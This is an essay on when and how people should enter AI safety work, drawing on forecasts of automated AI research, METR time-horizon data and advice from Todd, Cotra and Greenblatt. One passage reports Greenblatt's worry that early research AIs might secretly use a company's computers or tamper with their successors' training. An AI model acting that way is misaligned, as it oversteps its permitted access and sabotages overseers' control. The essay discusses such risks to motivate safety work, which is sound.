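How soon a person should start depends on how soon AI will automate research, and many forecasters now expect that to happen earlier than they did in 2025. In February 2025, Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the chance of automation was 25 per cent within four years and about 50 per cent within eight, or by early 2033. In May 2026, Todd told 80,000 Hours that Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance at 60 per cent by the end of 2028. Todd thought many researchers at the leading companies shared that view.

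### How the forecasts changed

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours if the answers were checkable.

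That is faster than Greenblatt expected in his interview, when models could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. He thought they would reach eight or sixteen hours in a little under two years. In between, he became less confident in rapid progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that models had not reached eight hours by that August, as had seemed possible.

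He had also told 80,000 Hours that AI able to do week-long tasks would be fairly close to automating a research engineer's job. At the November rate, models would be able to do week-long (40-hour) tasks in two months and year-long (2,000-hour) tasks in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. At the old rate, year-long tasks would take until mid-2030. But a research engineer does only part of AI R&D, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

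Errors in measuring the horizon affect these dates less than errors in estimating its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the November rate, that would move the dates by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

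However, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The recent gains came in the harder range, so this difference doesn't explain the faster growth.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If internal horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much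 more slowly between June and October, so the delay could be far longer.

The forecasts changed most after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic was advancing capabilities at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

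In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied on this evidence more than on any other. They used METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

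This milestone is easier to reach than full automation as Greenblatt described it. Lifland and colleagues define it roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers working without AI. A company might prefer the AI researchers and still get much better results from using both, so human research could remain valuable for a while after the date they forecast.

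Cotra now works at METR, but she had no part in the Anthropic assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her earlier forecasts show how much one result can change a forecaster's view. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours, measured on a revised set of tasks, is close to her January prediction.

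In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. He reasoned that labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing power stopping it, but that such a shortage could still come later. For deciding when to start, the date of automation matters more than the acceleration, because human research could lose its value whether or not progress then accelerates.

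### Todd's timing argument

Todd described three scenarios to 80,000 Hours, and he doesn't tell everyone to plan for the earliest one. In the shortest, companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and much more general AI follows by about 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the longest, current methods stop yielding gains and more computing power becomes too expensive, so progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

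Some people argue for acting as if the shortest scenario is true, because the world would be least prepared for it and anyone who turned out to be wrong could usually change plans later. Todd answered that a student who has just started college might not graduate in time. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Planning for a later date could therefore do more good on average, despite a real chance of being too late.

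A person's ability rises with career capital (skills, reputation and contacts), while leverage falls as more people enter the field. Todd placed the best year for a person's impact where the two curves cross. More exactly, impact depends on ability multiplied by leverage, so it peaks when another year's percentage gain in ability just offsets the loss in leverage. If leverage falls by 20 per cent a year, waiting increases impact only while ability grows by more than 25 per cent a year.

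Young people can keep up that growth for longer, so Todd thought they should generally focus on the middle scenario, while established people could focus on the shortest. He suggested that people in general plan for a date slightly later than the shortest scenario.

### Train first or start now

This illustration compares a year of safety research now with a year of it five years from now, assuming that human research is worth nothing once AI has automated it. Relative to a year now, the later year is worth the factor by which the person's ability has grown, multiplied by the chance that AI has not yet automated research.

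| Person | Growth in ability | Chance still open | Value of a year now | Value of a year in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | 10 times | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Established researcher | 1.5 times | 40% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Graduate who expects early automation | 10 times | 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Graduate, if work now is worth three times as much | 10 times | 40% | 3 | 4 |

The graduate should train and the established researcher should act now. Training is better for the graduate if the chance is above 10 per cent, so at 5 per cent the graduate should act now too. If present work is worth three times as much, perhaps because few people are doing it, that threshold rises to 30 per cent, and training is still slightly better for the graduate. Even without that increase, training is better for the established researcher only if the chance is above 67 per cent.

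Which forecast the graduate uses can therefore change the answer. A straight line between Greenblatt's two 2025 estimates gives a nearly 60 per cent chance that the period will still be open at the end of 2031, so training is the better choice. Clark's estimate gives a 40 per cent chance that it will still be open at the end of 2028, and the chance would be lower by the end of 2031. Someone who thinks Lifland and colleagues are probably right might put the 2031 chance below 10 per cent.

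Shorter training is a hedge. If two years of training tripled a graduate's ability, and Clark's 40 per cent is right, a year of work afterwards would be worth 1.2 times as much as a year of work now. Todd told 80,000 Hours that many people had moved into AI safety within months. They took an introductory course, asked people at organisations they liked how to become a strong candidate in three months, and applied for jobs and fellowships. He also recommended doing a piece of real work to show employers. Many of these jobs are very competitive, and he suggested that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere.

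The example leaves out several considerations. Someone who starts now can work in all five years and learn on the job, while someone who trains first may still get several productive years if automation comes late. Research could keep some value after automation, especially for people inside the leading companies. Training loses value if AI learns the same skills first, which is more likely for running experiments than for choosing which ones to run. The example also assumes that the danger doesn't depend on when automation comes. If early automation is the most dangerous, work that helps in that case deserves extra weight.

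### Choosing the work

Cotra advises people to specialise now in what AI will be worst at later, which requires predicting its weaknesses. She told 80,000 Hours that AI would be better at tasks where success shows quickly. A reader can judge a strategy paper in minutes, and that judgement can be used to train a model, but it takes much longer to find out whether a model can run a year-long project involving thousands of people and robots. This reasoning favours specialising in carrying out practical and political projects over writing plans for them.

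She also pointed out that a hard theoretical problem may need several insights, each depending on the one before. A hundred AI systems can search for the next insight together, but they can't skip it. This is a reason to start early on theory if people can find even one of those insights before AI takes over the research.

Cotra's case for projects with long lead times is weaker if automation is close. In the interview, she expected AI to become better than top human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. A factory that takes five years to build would be ready in time, but would come too late if AI automates research in 2027. With so little time, long projects make sense mainly if they are useful before they are finished, or if AI can complete them.

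Another of her priorities could help much sooner. She wanted AI companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, even without a product release, and to report their most worrying safety incidents. Her plan for using AI labour on safety depends on people noticing that automation has begun, and the redactions in METR's assessment show how little the public may learn. She also wanted governments to adopt AI faster, so that regulators could keep up with the companies they oversee.

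Greenblatt's technical priorities, such as detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal workings, would help most if the first AIs to do research are untrustworthy. He told 80,000 Hours that such systems might use a company's computers without its knowledge or tamper with the training of their successors. He thought the safety community had focused too much on optimistic cases, since much of the risk lies in desperate ones. That is a reason to prefer safeguards that a rushed company could put in place with few people, and to have capable people inside such a company before the rush begins.

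Todd stressed work outside research. He told 80,000 Hours that when it surveyed groups it considered effective, many said they most needed people for operations, which includes management, accounting and hiring. Communications was another large gap, and policy and government still needed many people. He thought it was quite possible to enter such roles in a couple of months without a background in AI.

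Someone with ten years' experience in business or law may therefore not need to retrain as a researcher, and could start using their career capital at once. This work may also stay valuable for longer. Cotra said AI was much worse at helping with her grant decisions and emails than with her friends' machine-learning research. Even if AI wrote the terms of an agreement between governments, people would probably still have to meet and approve it.

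### Slowing AI down

Some people think a slowdown would do more good than any of this research. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Todd also told 80,000 Hours that a pause of even a year or two would be very helpful if AI began rapidly improving itself. He doubted companies would pause on their own, so he wanted people to start building political support.

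Campaigning for a delay could be worth more than doing research. Suppose again that 600 people work on safety. A one-year delay before automation would give them another 600 person-years. Someone who spent a year campaigning and raised the chance of that delay by one percentage point would add six person-years on average, while a year of research adds one. Raising the chance by a sixth of a percentage point would add as much as the year of research. But 600 campaigners who each raised it by that much would together make the delay certain, so few people in a large movement can expect to have that much effect. The calculation also assumes that the time gained goes to good research, and that no other developer uses it to catch up.

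Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her plan was compatible with a pause, and that she hoped for one on the brink of an intelligence explosion. She saw AI labour as a way to use the extra time. A slowdown could also be partial, because companies can choose how much of their AI labour goes into making AI more capable. She preferred a gradual slowdown to stopping for ten years and then making a sudden jump.

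That answers the charge that the two approaches conflict, but a person still has to choose how to spend each year. People with political contacts or a talent for persuasion have a strong reason to work on slowing AI down, and success would make other people's research more valuable. A slowdown would also improve the odds for the graduate who chose to train. But the practical obstacles are serious. Cotra thought an agreement between companies to devote half their computing power to safety would probably run into antitrust law, and that a legal requirement would need regulators with enough expertise to decide what counts as safety research.

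### From salaries to AI labour

Cotra proposed that funders change what they pay for as AI improves. When 80,000 Hours interviewed her, she was an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that later became Coefficient Giving. More than 80 per cent of its grant money went to salaries. She said that in a few years, if AI became better than most of the people Open Philanthropy funded, most of the money should perhaps buy AI labour instead.

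Cotra wanted the organisation to keep testing which parts of its grantees' work AI could do, and to be ready to spend heavily when the results were good. If AI became excellent at mathematics, for example, a funder might move money towards mathematical safety research. This would require faster decisions. Grant proposals usually started with a junior employee and passed through up to four layers of approval, which she thought unsuitable for spending a billion dollars on one kind of automated research.

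A funder with money might also be unable to buy access to the best models, if the leading company kept them to itself or charged too much. Cotra suggested holding shares in chip makers, which would probably rise in value along with the price of computing power. A funder could also own chips and rent them out until they were needed for safety work, though it would still need a company's permission to run the best models on them.

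This shift is another risk of training first instead of starting now. A researcher who finishes training in five years might have to compete with AI for grants. People who can direct AI researchers and judge their results would have a better chance of getting funding.

Donors face a similar choice between spending now and saving. Todd told 80,000 Hours that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. Money saved now could buy far more research later by paying for AI labour, but only if a company is willing to sell that labour.
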